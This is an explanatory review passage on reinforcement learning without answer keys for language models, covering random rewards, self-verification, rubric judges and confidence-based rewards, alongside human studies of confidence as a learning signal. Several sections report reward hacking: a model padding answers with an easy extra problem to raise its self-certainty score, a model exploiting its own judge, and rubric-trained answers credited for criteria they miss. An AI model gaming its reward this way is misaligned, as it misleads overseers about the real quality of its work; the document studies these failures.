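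Random rewards could strengthen the habit through clipping, a part of GRPO that ignores an update if it would push a token's probability further beyond a set limit. Under random rewards, upward and downward pushes cancel on average until a probability passes the limit, after which only pushes back toward the old value count. If the limit is a 20% change, a token with a probability of 0.01 can pass the upper limit of 0.012 and then be pushed back down. The upper limit for a token with a probability of 0.9 would be 1.08, which it can't reach, so any corrective pushes it gets are upward. Clipping therefore favours what the model already tends to write. When Shao, Li and colleagues removed it, the gains depended on chance, appearing in some runs but not others.

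Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the result to contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly written problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers of the network that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which could also include questions the model had learned to solve.

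Contamination may not fully explain the gains either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data it describes as free of overlap with Qwen's, and found that clipping under random rewards mainly changed how varied the model's choices were. Gupta and Joshi describe evidence that clipping is too weak to explain the gains and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. They regard the mechanism as unsettled.

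Whatever the mechanism, a higher test score does not prove that a reward taught the model anything. A new scheme that added 22 points to this model's MATH-500 score would have beaten random rewards by 0.6 points. A convincing test needs a random-reward comparison, at least one other family of models, and problems written after the model's training data was collected. On the 2025 AIME, which postdates all the models in the study, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This caution applies widely because 44 of the 46 model-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used Qwen. It does not settle the debate, noted by Liu and colleagues, over whether RLVR gives models new reasoning abilities or mainly brings out existing ones.

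### Models that check their own work

Self-verification, which lies between external and internal reward, depends on how well a model judges its own answers. When Shao, Luo and colleagues asked a model to write a proof and assess it in a single response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws in it.

To train that separate verifier, the researchers collected 17,503 problems from mathematics competitions and had experts score a sample of model-written proofs. A complete proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The verifier's reward was higher the closer its score was to the expert's. It could still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score while reporting errors that didn't exist, so the researchers trained a second checker, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported errors were real.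 With its feedback, the average quality of the verifier's reports, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

The model that writes proofs then had to grade its own work. If it followed the required format, its reward was

*R* = 0.76*s* + 0.24(1 − |*s*′ − *s*|)*m*

where *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ the score the model gave itself, and *m* the meta-verifier's score for the self-assessment. Suppose the proof is worthless, so *s* = 0. If the model claims a perfect score, it earns nothing. If it admits the failure and explains it accurately, it earns 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The model therefore does best by finding and repairing its errors before it submits, and honesty still pays when it cannot repair them.

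DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human scored 90. Mathematical experts graded these proofs. The results depended on heavy computation. The system generated 64 initial proofs per problem, assessed each proof 64 times and went through up to 16 rounds of revision.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels entirely replaced expert ones. The system assessed each new proof many times and kept a low score only if enough meta-assessments confirmed the faults. It gave a proof a 1 if repeated checks found no genuine fault. In spot checks, the automatic labels agreed well with experts, but if every assessment had missed an error, the flawed proof would have entered the training data labelled as correct.

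He and colleagues tested a simpler form of self-verification on Countdown, a puzzle like the one with 3, 8, 12 and 25. They trained two small Qwen models on 4,000 puzzles. Each model proposed an expression and then, in response to a second prompt, judged it true or false. The paper calls this verdict the reward "used during training" and treats training on the true score as a separate condition. It mentions once a ground-truth scoring program for computing rewards, but the researchers most likely used that program to measure results and to train the comparison model.

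Around step 200, the verdicts matched the true scores less often, which He and colleagues interpret as the model trying to exploit its own judge. Agreement then recovered and settled above 0.5, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. An agreement rate just above 0.5 is weak evidence of good judgement, because a judge that accepted everything would reach 0.6 if 60% of the solutions were right. The stronger evidence is that accuracy on separate puzzles rose well above what the same models reached when rewarded for their own certainty.

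Success also depended on how well the model followed instructions. A version already trained to follow instructions improved from above 60% accuracy to above 80%, and it learned with either of two checking prompts. Its base model learned only with the longer prompt, which included a list of checks and an instruction not to look for a new solution. These puzzles have unusually clear rules, so the result may not extend to tasks where judging an answer is as hard as writing one.

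### Rubrics and judges

A medical explanation or a research report often has no answer key or simple test. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions the main side effects", and have a language model judge which ones an answer meets. The reward is a weighted total of the criteria met. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained a model to write a separate rubric for each question. Research agents trained with these rubrics scored higher on a report-writing benchmark than agents trained with general human-written rubrics or with rubrics written by GPT-5.

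A rubric adds a second way to fail, because its criteria can be bad even if the judge applies them perfectly. In a medical experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a weak judge became less reliable as training went on, and the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't actually meet rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. Yet other judges, comparing answers without the rubric, preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model had learned to satisfy a rubric that left out much of what made an answer good.

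Some methods avoid the judge by rewarding the model according to the probability it gives a reference answer after its own reasoning. In one test on general questions, this score ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model-based verifier and 61% for a rule-based one. The score is still too low for correct answers worded differently from the reference, and a person still has to know the answer and supply it.

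## Confidence as a learning signal in people

People often get better at a task although nobody tells them which of their answers were right. Practice alone can sharpen perception, for instance, so that a trained eye picks out details that it once missed. One explanation is that confidence does the work of the missing feedback. If people feel surer than usual about an answer, the brain treats the answer as a success, and if they feel less sure than usual, it treats it as a failure. The learning signal is then a confidence prediction error:

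δ = *c* − *c̄*

where *c* is the confidence felt on a choice and *c̄* the confidence expected from past choices. It is the reward prediction error with confidence in place of reward.

### Learning to see faint patterns

Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback*, tested this idea on 29 women. On each trial, a patch of faint stripes, tilted 20 degrees to one side or the other of a reference line, appeared in visual noise for a tenth of a second. The volunteer rated her confidence on a sliding scale before reporting the direction of the tilt, because making a choice can inflate confidence in it. She received no feedback on whether she was right.

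A program adjusted the contrast of the stripes to keep accuracy near 80%, so volunteers who improved could judge fainter patterns. Over nine training runs in a brain scanner, the contrast they needed fell from 8.64% to 7.68%. Between tests a week before training and a day after it, thresholds improved for the reference line used in training and did not change for the other one, so the volunteers had learned something more specific than how to do the task. The advantage for the trained line remained ten weeks later, but was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047, against the usual cut-off of 0.05).

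Confidence was informative enough to have guided this learning. Accuracy was close to chance when the volunteers were least confident and rose steadily with confidence. But exposure to the patterns alone might have produced the same improvement, so the case that confidence guided the learning depends on a model of the learning and on the brain scans.

### How confidence can separate signal from noise

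The model has two detectors, one for each direction of tilt, and two decision units that collect their output. Signal weights connect each detector to the decision unit for the same direction, and noise weights connect it to the opposite one. The more active unit usually determines the choice, and the size of the difference between the units determines confidence. After each choice, the connections into the chosen unit change:

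*w* ← *w* + αδ*EA*

Here *w* is the weight of a connection, *E* the activity of its detector, *A* the activity of the chosen unit and α the speed of learning. Multiplying by *E* and *A* makes the connections that contributed most to the choice change the most. Expected confidence *c̄* then moves part of the way toward *c*.

Suppose the signal weights are 0.6, the noise weights are 0.2 and α is 0.1. A clear clockwise patch drives the clockwise detector to 0.8 and the other to 0.4, so the clockwise unit's activity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The volunteer chooses clockwise, and her confidence is 0.2 higher than expected. The signal weight rises by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.56 = 0.0090, and the noise weight rises by half as much. Next, a murky patch drives both detectors to 0.6. She guesses clockwise with confidence 0.2 lower than expected, and both weights fall by 0.0059. Together, the two trials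 raise the signal weight from 0.600 to 0.603 and lower the noise weight from 0.200 to 0.199.

The rule works only if confidence is higher on clear trials than on unclear ones. This discrimination matters much more than calibration. If a volunteer were 20 points too confident on every trial, her expected confidence would also settle 20 points too high, and the two errors would cancel. Consistent with this, average confidence had almost no relation to how much people learned (r = 0.07).

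Guggenmos and colleagues fitted the model to the volunteers' choices and ratings and found that the signal weights rose during training while the noise weights fell. Volunteers whose weights changed more also improved more. This is weaker support than it seems, because the weights and the measure of improvement came from the same training session.

### Confidence in the striatum

In the scans, activity in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum and a major target of dopamine neurons, rose with expected confidence at the start of a trial. When the patch appeared, activity there rose with the confidence prediction error. The ventral tegmental area, a midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons, also responded to the error. Earlier studies had found a similar pattern in the striatum when people expected and then received rewards.

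The link to individual learning was weaker. Volunteers with a stronger error signal in the left ventral striatum tended to learn more (r = 0.40, one-tailed test), which corresponds to about 16% of the variation in learning between people. With 29 volunteers, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.04 and 0.67. In the right ventral striatum, the measured correlation was 0.27 and not statistically significant.

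In the exchange published with *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback*, reviewers suggested that the striatum might have responded to a surprisingly visible pattern rather than to confidence. Guggenmos and colleagues removed the effect of stimulus strength in a further analysis, and the confidence signal remained. They accepted that brain scans cannot show that the signal caused the learning. Their volunteers also had to rate their confidence on every trial, so it is unclear whether the signal would occur in someone who looked at the patterns without rating their confidence.

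The closest thing to an independent test is a Glasgow study, *Distinct basal ganglia contributions to learning from implicit and explicit value signals* (Balsdon, Pisauro and Philiastides, 2024), in which 23 people judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. They could then bet on their answer, which doubled the points they stood to win or lose. They saw their points on a random half of the trials, and on the rest they saw question marks and had to estimate the points themselves.

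Betting had some of the effect of real feedback. After a trial without feedback, people were more likely to repeat their response to the same motion if they had bet on it, much as they were after seeing that they had won points. Of three learning models, the one that used confidence on every trial, including trials with feedback, fit best.

Balsdon and colleagues recorded scalp voltages and brain scans at the same time. They used the voltages to estimate how favourable an outcome each person's brain registered on each trial, then looked for matching activity in the scans. Estimates from trials with feedback matched activity in the ventral striatum, while those from trials without feedback, which reflected confidence, matched activity higher up, in the dorsal striatum. The two signals may converge in the external globus pallidus, another part of the basal ganglia, but the researchers formed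 that hypothesis after seeing the data and describe the effect as small.

The dorsal location differs from the ventral one that Guggenmos and colleagues reported, and timing may explain why. Guggenmos and colleagues measured confidence as the pattern appeared, whereas Balsdon and colleagues measured its return several seconds later, when feedback was due. By then the volunteers were following an instruction to estimate their points, so the dorsal signal could reflect expected winnings instead of confidence. Both studies link confidence to the striatum, but it remains unclear which part of the striatum learns from confidence.

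### Choices without visible payoffs

In a perceptual task, every trial brings new evidence, and confidence partly reflects how clear that evidence is. In *The value of confidence*, Ptasczynski, Steinecker and colleagues (2022) instead studied 64 people choosing between options whose payoffs stayed hidden. In each of 11 blocks, the volunteers learned the value of five new symbols. On each trial, they chose one of two symbols and rated their confidence from 0 to 10, and a scratch card then showed how many euros the choice had earned.

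After 9 to 18 such trials, the cards stayed covered for 5, 10 or 15 choices and then became visible again. The volunteers knew that the hidden winnings still counted. Two blocks without a covered stretch served as a comparison.

People learned while the cards were visible, choosing the better symbol 63% of the time in the first stretch and 77% in the last. While the cards were covered, accuracy did not change significantly (p = 0.726), but confidence rose (p = 0.002), and it rose more for more valuable symbols. Some of this increase apparently lasted, because confidence in the final stretch averaged 0.58 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.55 in the blocks without a covered stretch.

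Other signs of self-reinforcement were weaker. People became somewhat more consistent when the same pair of symbols came up again, but the trend was not significant (p = 0.064). The share of volunteers who were perfectly consistent rose from 19% at a pair's second appearance to 64% at its third. But few pairs can have appeared three times in so short a stretch, and perfect consistency is easier over fewer comparisons. The volunteers also rated each symbol's value before and after the covered stretch. Stronger preferences should have raised the ratings of good symbols relative to bad ones, but there was no significant overall effect (p = 0.522). In an exploratory analysis, the expected pattern was stronger after longer covered stretches.

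### How early preferences can grow

Ptasczynski and colleagues proposed that, when no payoff is visible, confidence changes the value of the chosen option:

*V* ← *V* + γ(*c* − *c̄*)

where *V* is the value the person assigns to that option and γ sets how strongly confidence affects it. In the version that fitted best, expected confidence *c̄* is a single running average over all the options.

Suppose three symbols all pay €20 on average, but after some lucky and unlucky draws a volunteer values A at €23, B at €20 and C at €18. Let confidence be one tenth of the difference in value between the two symbols on offer, and let γ be 5. Expected confidence starts at 0.40 and moves a fifth of the way toward each new rating. Five choices with the cards covered could go as follows.

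| Choice | Confidence | Expected confidence | Prediction error | Value of the chosen symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.10 | A: €23.0 → €23.5 |
| B over C | 0.20 | 0.42 | −0.22 | B: €20.0 → €18.9 |
| A over B | 0.46 | 0.38 | +0.08 | A: €23.5 → €23.9 |
| A over C | 0.59 | 0.39 | +0.20 | A: €23.9 → €24.9 |
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.43 | +0.17 | A: €24.9 → €25.8 |

The gap in value between A and B has grown from €3 to €6.90, although the volunteer has learned nothing about what either symbol pays. B lost value even though the volunteer chose it, because that choice felt less certain than usual. A can keep gaining value as long as choosing it feels more certain than the average choice. If each symbol had its own expected confidence, A's would gradually rise to match the confidence the volunteer feels when choosing it, and its gains would shrink.

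The invented numbers make the process look faster than it is, but they illustrate why learning from confidence can help perception and do little for these choices. The weights in the perceptual task improve because confidence varies with the clarity of the pattern. When people make these choices, their confidence comes only from estimates they already have, as it largely does for a language model rewarded for its own certainty.

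### Rival explanations

A preference could also strengthen for reasons unrelated to confidence. In cognitive dissonance theory, which Leon Festinger developed in the 1950s, people feel discomfort after rejecting an option that had some appeal, and they reduce that discomfort by valuing the chosen option more and the rejected one less. Psychologists call the result choice-induced preference change. Critics challenged the methods behind the early evidence, partly because a choice can reveal a preference that an earlier, imprecise rating missed. A later rating may then move toward the chosen option even if the preference has not changed. Ptasczynski and colleagues cite newer studies that support the effect.

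The two theories make opposite predictions about confidence. Dissonance should be greatest after a hard choice, when confidence is low, so the chosen option should gain the most value then. Under the confidence rule, the chosen option gains little value or loses some when confidence is low.

Ptasczynski and colleagues compared six models using a score that improves with a closer fit to people's choices and worsens with extra adjustable parameters. Their version of mere choice adds the same amount after every choice, so it does not test dissonance theory's prediction about hard choices.

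| Explanation | What happens to the chosen option while payoffs are hidden | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, with one expectation for all options | Value changes by γ(*c* − *c̄*) | 1 |
| Confidence, with a separate expectation for each option | Value changes by γ(*c* − *c̄*), with its own *c̄* | 2 |
| Perseveration | Value stays the same, but the person tends to repeat the last choice from that pair | 3 |
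| Mere choice | Value rises by a fixed amount | 4 |
| No change | Value stays the same | 5 |
| Devaluation | Value falls toward zero, as if the hidden payoff were nothing | 6 |

The devaluation model did worst, and its best-fitting rate of devaluation was exactly zero for 96.9% of the volunteers. The top four models were harder to separate. Both confidence models and the mere-choice model correctly predicted that confidence would rise, but they also predicted a rise in accuracy that did not appear in the data. In simulations of the confidence models, this rise was at most about one percentage point over ten trials, which the experiment could easily have missed. The perseveration model correctly predicted flat accuracy but could not account for the growing confidence. Only the confidence models generally predicted a larger rise in confidence for more valuable symbols, and the winning model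 did so most reliably.

People whose valuations changed quickly in response to visible payoffs also tended to have larger fitted values of γ (r = 0.52), which fits the idea that confidence and reward drive a common learning process. Ptasczynski and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the effects are subtle and could be false positives. Their data are stronger evidence that confidence can grow without feedback than that confidence changes what people value.

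### A dopamine signal for repeated actions

Recent work on mice makes perseveration a more serious rival explanation, because it identifies a dopamine signal that could produce it. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right for a reward depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or mostly low. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, behaved like an action prediction error, which is the action taken (counted as 1) minus how strongly the brain had predicted it. If a mouse turns left after high tones and its brain had predicted that turn with a strength of 0.6, the error is 0.4. The error strengthens the link between the tones and the turn, so the brain predicts a left turn more strongly the next time it hears high tones.

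Several findings support this interpretation. The dopamine response shrank as the mice learned, and it was smaller when a mouse had made the same response to the same sound the time before. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. Unexpectedly large or small rewards had no significant effect on it. Using light to trigger dopamine release as a mouse made its choice gradually led it to favour that response, but triggering the release when the outcome arrived did not.

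A learner with only this signal repeats whatever it has been doing, right or wrong, and in simulations it never learned the task. Simulated learners with both this signal and reward prediction errors learned faster than those with reward prediction errors alone. The signal helps once reward has begun to favour the right response. Consistent with this, mice without the dopamine neurons that supply the tail of the striatum learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy.

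A similar signal in people could make choices more consistent without any self-evaluation. It would not explain why confidence rose in Ptasczynski and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is also limited because the mice repeated movements, while the human volunteers repeated their choice of a symbol. Still, the mouse results mean that greater consistency alone is poor evidence for learning from confidence.

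Interpreting brain scans raises a related problem, because dopamine can also signal surprises unrelated to reward. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine release in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as rewards. A striatal response to unexpectedly high confidence may therefore reflect surprise without the confidence being rewarding.

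### Whether confidence is rewarding

A more direct test is whether confidence can make something else attractive, as food does for a sound that regularly comes before it. Wolf, Nemecek and colleagues paired one short melody with dot patterns that people judged with high confidence and another with patterns they judged with low confidence (*Is confidence a form of internal reward?*, conference poster). Among 52 people, the first melody's pleasantness increased more than the second's (p = 0.0011), whether or not they had noticed the pairing.

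Bodily measures were less clear. Skin conductance, which reflects arousal, differed slightly between the melodies but did not have the usual shape of a skin conductance response. In the follow-up poster *Confidence as Internally-generated Reward in Pavlovian Conditioning*, Prugger, Wolf and colleagues found that the heart's response to the melodies grew after the pairing but did not differ between them. *Confidence-based learning*, the final project report from the German research foundation (DFG), describes physiological effects similar to those of external reward, a stronger claim than the heart-rate result supports.

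Prugger and colleagues also point out that people performed better on the high-confidence patterns, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of confidence from the effect of performance. The experiment had no neutral melody for comparison, so the difference might also reflect a dislike of uncertainty.

### When feedback is available

Confidence also affects how people learn from outside feedback. Frömer, Nassar and colleagues (2021), in *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning*, had 40 people learn how long to wait before pressing a button, using only feedback on their errors. Before each piece of feedback, they predicted how early or late they had been and rated their confidence in that prediction. People whose confidence better tracked the accuracy of their predictions learned faster. The researchers call this ability confidence calibration,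 although it is closer to discrimination. The ability can help a learner decide whether an error came from a wrong idea of how long to wait or from a badly timed press.

High confidence can also make people learn less from feedback. In *Confidence regulates feedback processing during human probabilistic learning* (2024), more confident people showed weaker electrical brain responses to feedback and changed their beliefs less after receiving it. When they could pay for further feedback, whether they did so depended on their confidence and not on their accuracy. Practice that raises confidence but not accuracy could therefore make people less willing to pay for the feedback that would correct them.

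## Confidence as a reward in language models

The volunteers in these experiments had to rate their confidence on a scale. A language model's confidence is easier to obtain, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token as it writes. Between May and July 2025, four groups of researchers proposed using these probabilities as the reward in training without an answer key. The general approach is called reinforcement learning from internal feedback (RLIF).

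### Four measures of confidence

The best-known method is Intuitor, which Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* and presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026. Its reward is self-certainty, which measures how far the next-token probabilities are from a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. At one position in the text,

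*C* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln(*N* × *p*ᵢ)

where *N* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. *C* is 0 when all tokens are equally likely. The reward for a response is the average of *C* over its tokens.

RENT, from Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

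*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and largest when all tokens are equally likely. The reward is the negative of the response's average entropy, so the model gets a higher reward when it is less uncertain.

RLSC, from Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, uses the probability of the whole response, *P*(*y*), which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Training tries to increase the average of this probability over the responses the model writes:

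*F* = Σ *P*(*y*)²

where the sum covers all possible responses. *F* is also the chance that two responses drawn independently are identical, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when the model always writes the same thing.

The fourth method, RLSF, comes from van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*. It uses the gap between the two most likely tokens:

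*G* = *p*₁ − *p*₂

where *p*₁ is the higher probability. RLSF averages this gap over the tokens of the final answer only, and ignores the reasoning before it.

These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose a vocabulary has only four tokens. In one case, the model gives them probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, so the first token is nearly certain. In the other, the probabilities are 0.499, 0.499, 0.001 and 0.001, so the next token is almost certainly one of the first two, with equal odds for each.

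| Measure | Nearly sure | Coin flip | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 2.08 | 2.42 | Coin flip |
| Negative entropy | −0.17 | −0.71 | Nearly sure |
| Chance that two draws match | 0.94 | 0.50 | Nearly sure |
| Gap between the top two | 0.96 | 0 | Nearly sure |

The coin flip gets a higher self-certainty score because the measure gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight. The two tokens at 0.001 raise the score more than the three at 0.01, and the tie at the top hardly matters. Entropy weights each token by its probability, so the tie dominates. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, and almost none of them has a realistic chance of coming next. Self-certainty therefore depends largely on how close to zero the model pushes the probabilities of unlikely tokens, and it has no upper limit because those probabilities can always be lower.

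None of the four measures is the model's confidence in its final answer. A model that has written 7 × 8 = 54 will probably be almost certain of 54 when it states its result, because it is repeating a number already in the text. A model that answers 12 in five of eight attempts and 15 in the other three may be almost certain of the last token every time, even though its answers differ. Its confidence in 12 would be the total probability of reaching 12 by any chain of thought, which can't be determined from a single response.

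RLSF comes closest, because it measures confidence only in the answer. Prabhudesai and colleagues found some support for that choice. Low entropy in the last few tokens of a response correlated most strongly with accuracy, while low entropy early in the response correlated little.

### How Intuitor compares with an answer key

Intuitor uses GRPO with each response's self-certainty as the reward. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen models on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. For the two smaller models, each update used seven responses to each of 128 problems. They also trained copies of the models using GRPO with rewards based on the correct answers.

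They tested the models on MATH-500, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The model names include the approximate number of weights, in billions.

| Model | Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None (untrained) | 9.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| | Correct answer | 56.0 | 74.7 | 5.6 |
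| | Self-certainty | 53.0 | 71.1 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None (untrained) | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 |
| | Correct answer | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 |
| | Self-certainty | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None (untrained) | 63.6 | 55.3 | 2.6 |
| | Correct answer | 75.0 | 82.9 | 20.0 |
| | Self-certainty | 75.0 | 87.3 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None (untrained) | 67.4 | 75.1 | 22.0 |
| | Correct answer | 75.8 | 91.7 | 29.6 |
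| | Self-certainty | 77.0 | 92.3 | 30.0 |

In mathematics, rewarding self-certainty produced scores within four points of those from rewarding correct answers for the two smaller models, and equal or higher scores for the two larger ones.

Training on self-certainty also improved the models faster at first. After ten updates, the 1.5B model solved 36.8% of the MATH problems, compared with 29.6% for the copy trained on correct answers. The 3B model solved 61.8%, compared with 59.6%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a continuous score guides learning better than a right-or-wrong one. Part of the advantage may be that Intuitor can learn from more groups of responses. If a model has a 9% chance of solving each problem, all seven attempts in a group fail 52% of the time, and GRPO then learns nothing from that group. Two responses almost never have exactly the same self-certainty, so Intuitor gets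 an update from almost every group.

Much of the smallest model's gain probably came from producing less nonsense rather than from better mathematics. Before training, it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, which explains its score of 0.2% on school-level problems. Both rewards quickly reduced this.

The gains in programming are more surprising, since the models had trained only on mathematics, but they depended on a penalty that GRPO can apply when a model drifts from its original version. The 3B model scored 15.3% on LiveCodeBench with the penalty at its chosen strength and 8.1% without it, which was lower than before training, although its MATH-500 score barely changed. Some of the difference between the two rewards may also come from how well the models followed instructions. On one problem, the 3B model trained on correct answers returned only the placeholder from the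 template it was meant to fill in, while the one trained on self-certainty explained a method and wrote a program. For the 7B and 14B models, the two rewards gave almost the same programming scores.

Zhao and colleagues ran two of the checks that the results with random rewards call for. Random rewards severely damaged the 3B model, so not just any reward would have produced Intuitor's gains. Intuitor also worked outside the Qwen family. It raised a Llama model's mathematics score from 43.6% to 47.6% and an OLMo model's from 30.2% to 37.2%. Training on correct answers raised them to 49.4% and 37.4%. Accuracy stayed near zero on a Llama base model that had not learned to follow the chat format.

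### A frozen scorer and an easy extra problem

The model being trained computes self-certainty, so the standard changes with every update. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a fixed standard would be safer by having a frozen copy of the original model compute the self-certainty of each response.

It was less safe, because around the hundredth update the model learned to solve the given problem and then append a second problem with its solution. Responses suddenly became much longer and accuracy collapsed. The added text can raise the reward because the reward is an average over the whole response. To use invented numbers, if an answer has 200 tokens with an average self-certainty of 20, adding 300 tokens of predictable text with an average of 26 raises the overall average to 23.6 without improving the answer.

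When the scorer was the current model, updated throughout training, the trick did not appear and accuracy stayed stable. Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer with the model prevents this kind of exploitation. But in their work with larger models, the 7B model already tended to go on to an unrelated problem after solving the given one, and training with the original settings strengthened this habit even though the scorer was updated. A simpler prompt, smaller updates and more responses per question fixed this. Updating the scorer may therefore make the exploit harder to find without removing the incentive for it.

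Using the score only to rank responses also matters. When Zhao and colleagues adjusted the weights directly to increase self-certainty, without GRPO, self-certainty rose quickly and accuracy rose at first, but then the model collapsed. Direct training can raise the score by lowering the probabilities of unlikely tokens everywhere, without changing the reasoning. GRPO treats each score as a fixed number and changes only how likely the model is to write each response.

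Other measures of confidence have their own problems with length. Every extra token lowers the probability of a whole response. When Zhao and colleagues used the logarithm of this probability as the reward, responses rapidly became shorter and accuracy fell. When they averaged the logarithm over the tokens, responses became too long instead. With negative entropy as the reward, the 1.5B model ended up repeating a single character regardless of the prompt.

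### Results for RENT, RLSC and RLSF

Prabhudesai and colleagues had more success with entropy, perhaps because they started from models that already followed instructions. They trained six models on each of five sets of questions and compared RENT with a reward for putting the answer in the required format. RENT scored higher in 25 of the 30 comparisons. On AIME problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved the most, from 11.0% to 27.0% with RENT, while the format reward brought it to 15.6%.

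For four of the five sets, however, the models trained on the test questions themselves, though without the answers. Only GSM8K had separate test questions. On those, RENT beat the format reward by 9.9 points for a Mistral model, but for the other five models the difference was between −0.7 and +1.0 points. The evidence that RENT helps with new questions is therefore much weaker than the overall results suggest.

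Prabhudesai and colleagues also compared four rewards that need no answer key, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. RENT averaged 57.7% over the five tests, while a majority-vote reward scored 55.9%, Intuitor 55.5% and random rewards 52.8%. RENT's lead over the majority-vote reward came entirely from the AIME, which has only 30 problems. On the other four tests, RENT averaged 65.4% and the majority-vote reward 65.6%.

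Li and colleagues used RLSC to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 10 or 20 updates on the 2024 AIME problems, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 51.4% to 72.6%. Random rewards raised the same model's score by 21.4 points, so this 21.2-point gain cannot show that confidence was responsible. The reported improvement on the 2024 AIME, from four of 30 problems to eight, was on the problems used for training.

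The details of RLSC's method add to the doubt. It multiplies each response's update by the response's probability, and one version adds a small constant, such as 0.1, to that probability. At an average of 0.98 per token, a 300-token response has a probability of about 0.002, so a constant of 0.1 is more than 40 times as large. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the average direction of learning, just as subtracting a baseline does not. In that version, most of each update from a long response would therefore be unrelated to the model's confidence.

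Unlike the other three methods, RLSF uses a frozen copy of the model to do all the scoring before reinforcement learning begins. For each question, the frozen model starts ten responses with its ten most likely first tokens and continues each one by always choosing the most likely next token. Adding "So the answer is" makes the model restate its answer, which helps locate it. The method ranks the ten responses by the gap in probability between the top two token choices in the answer. A second network learns to predict these rankings and then supplies the reward.

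That network learned something about quality without ever seeing a human rating. Given pairs of mathematical answers that people had compared, a version based on Qwen agreed with the human preference 76% of the time, and one based on Google's Gemma agreed 81% of the time. Networks trained on human ratings reached 97%. With RLSF, the Qwen model's score on GSM8K rose from 53.7% to 58.6%. Before RLSF, the model scored about the same (58.5%) when it wrote ten responses and kept the most confident one, but the trained model needed only one response. On another set of arithmetic problems, the trained model's accuracy fell slightly, from 79.4% to 78.1%.

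### Why people and GRPO amplify different things

Van Niekerk and colleagues cite Ptasczynski and colleagues as evidence that people learn from confidence when they have no outside feedback. But in that experiment, people's confidence rose while the payoffs were hidden, and their accuracy did not change significantly. The perceptual experiment by Guggenmos and colleagues would have been better support, because people did improve in it.

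The two learning rules also compare confidence with different baselines. In the model that best fitted people's choices, the brain compares confidence with one running average over all the options. This average moves about 14% of the way toward each new confidence rating, so the last ten ratings make up almost four-fifths of it. GRPO with a confidence reward compares the confidence of each answer only with that of other answers to the same question.

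Suppose a learner gives two answers to an easy question, with confidence of 0.95 and 0.89, and two to a hard one, with confidence of 0.35 and 0.29. For simplicity, assume the running average stays at 0.62, the mean of the four values.

| Question | Confidence in the answer | Signal with one running average | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | +0.33 | +1 |
| Easy | 0.89 | +0.27 | −1 |
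| Hard | 0.35 | −0.27 | +1 |
| Hard | 0.29 | −0.33 | −1 |

The running average strengthens both answers to the easy question and weakens both answers to the hard one, so it amplifies differences between questions. Ptasczynski and colleagues describe the expected effect on people's preferences as "the rich get richer and the poor get poorer".

GRPO removes differences in confidence between questions and amplifies differences between answers to the same question. The less certain answer to the easy question gets an advantage of −1 even though the learner is 89% confident in it, while an answer held with 35% confidence gets +1, the largest possible. The size of the difference between two answers doesn't matter, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Confidences of 0.921 and 0.919 would also give advantages of +1 and −1.

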